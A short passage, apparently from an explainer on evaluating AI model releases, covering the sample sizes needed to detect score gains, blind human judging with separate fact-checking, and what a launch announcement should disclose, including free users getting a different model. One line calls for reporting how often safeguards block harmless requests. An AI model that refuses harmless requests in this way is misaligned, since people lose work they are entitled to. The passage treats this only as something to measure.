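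The everyday sample has to be large. If each model answered a different random set of requests, the developer would need about 3,800 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 88% to 90%, but only about a dozen per model for a rise from 20% to 80%. A test with a few hundred questions can therefore detect a large gain in mathematics but miss a real one in everyday answers. Giving both models the same requests would reduce the number needed.

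People who don't know which model wrote each answer should judge the answers to everyday requests, and someone should check the facts separately, because the judges may prefer a confident mistake. The announcement should also list what got worse, how often safeguards block harmless requests, and which subscription plans include the model. Free users of ChatGPT chat with GPT-6 Luna, so Astra's scores wouldn't describe the answers they get.
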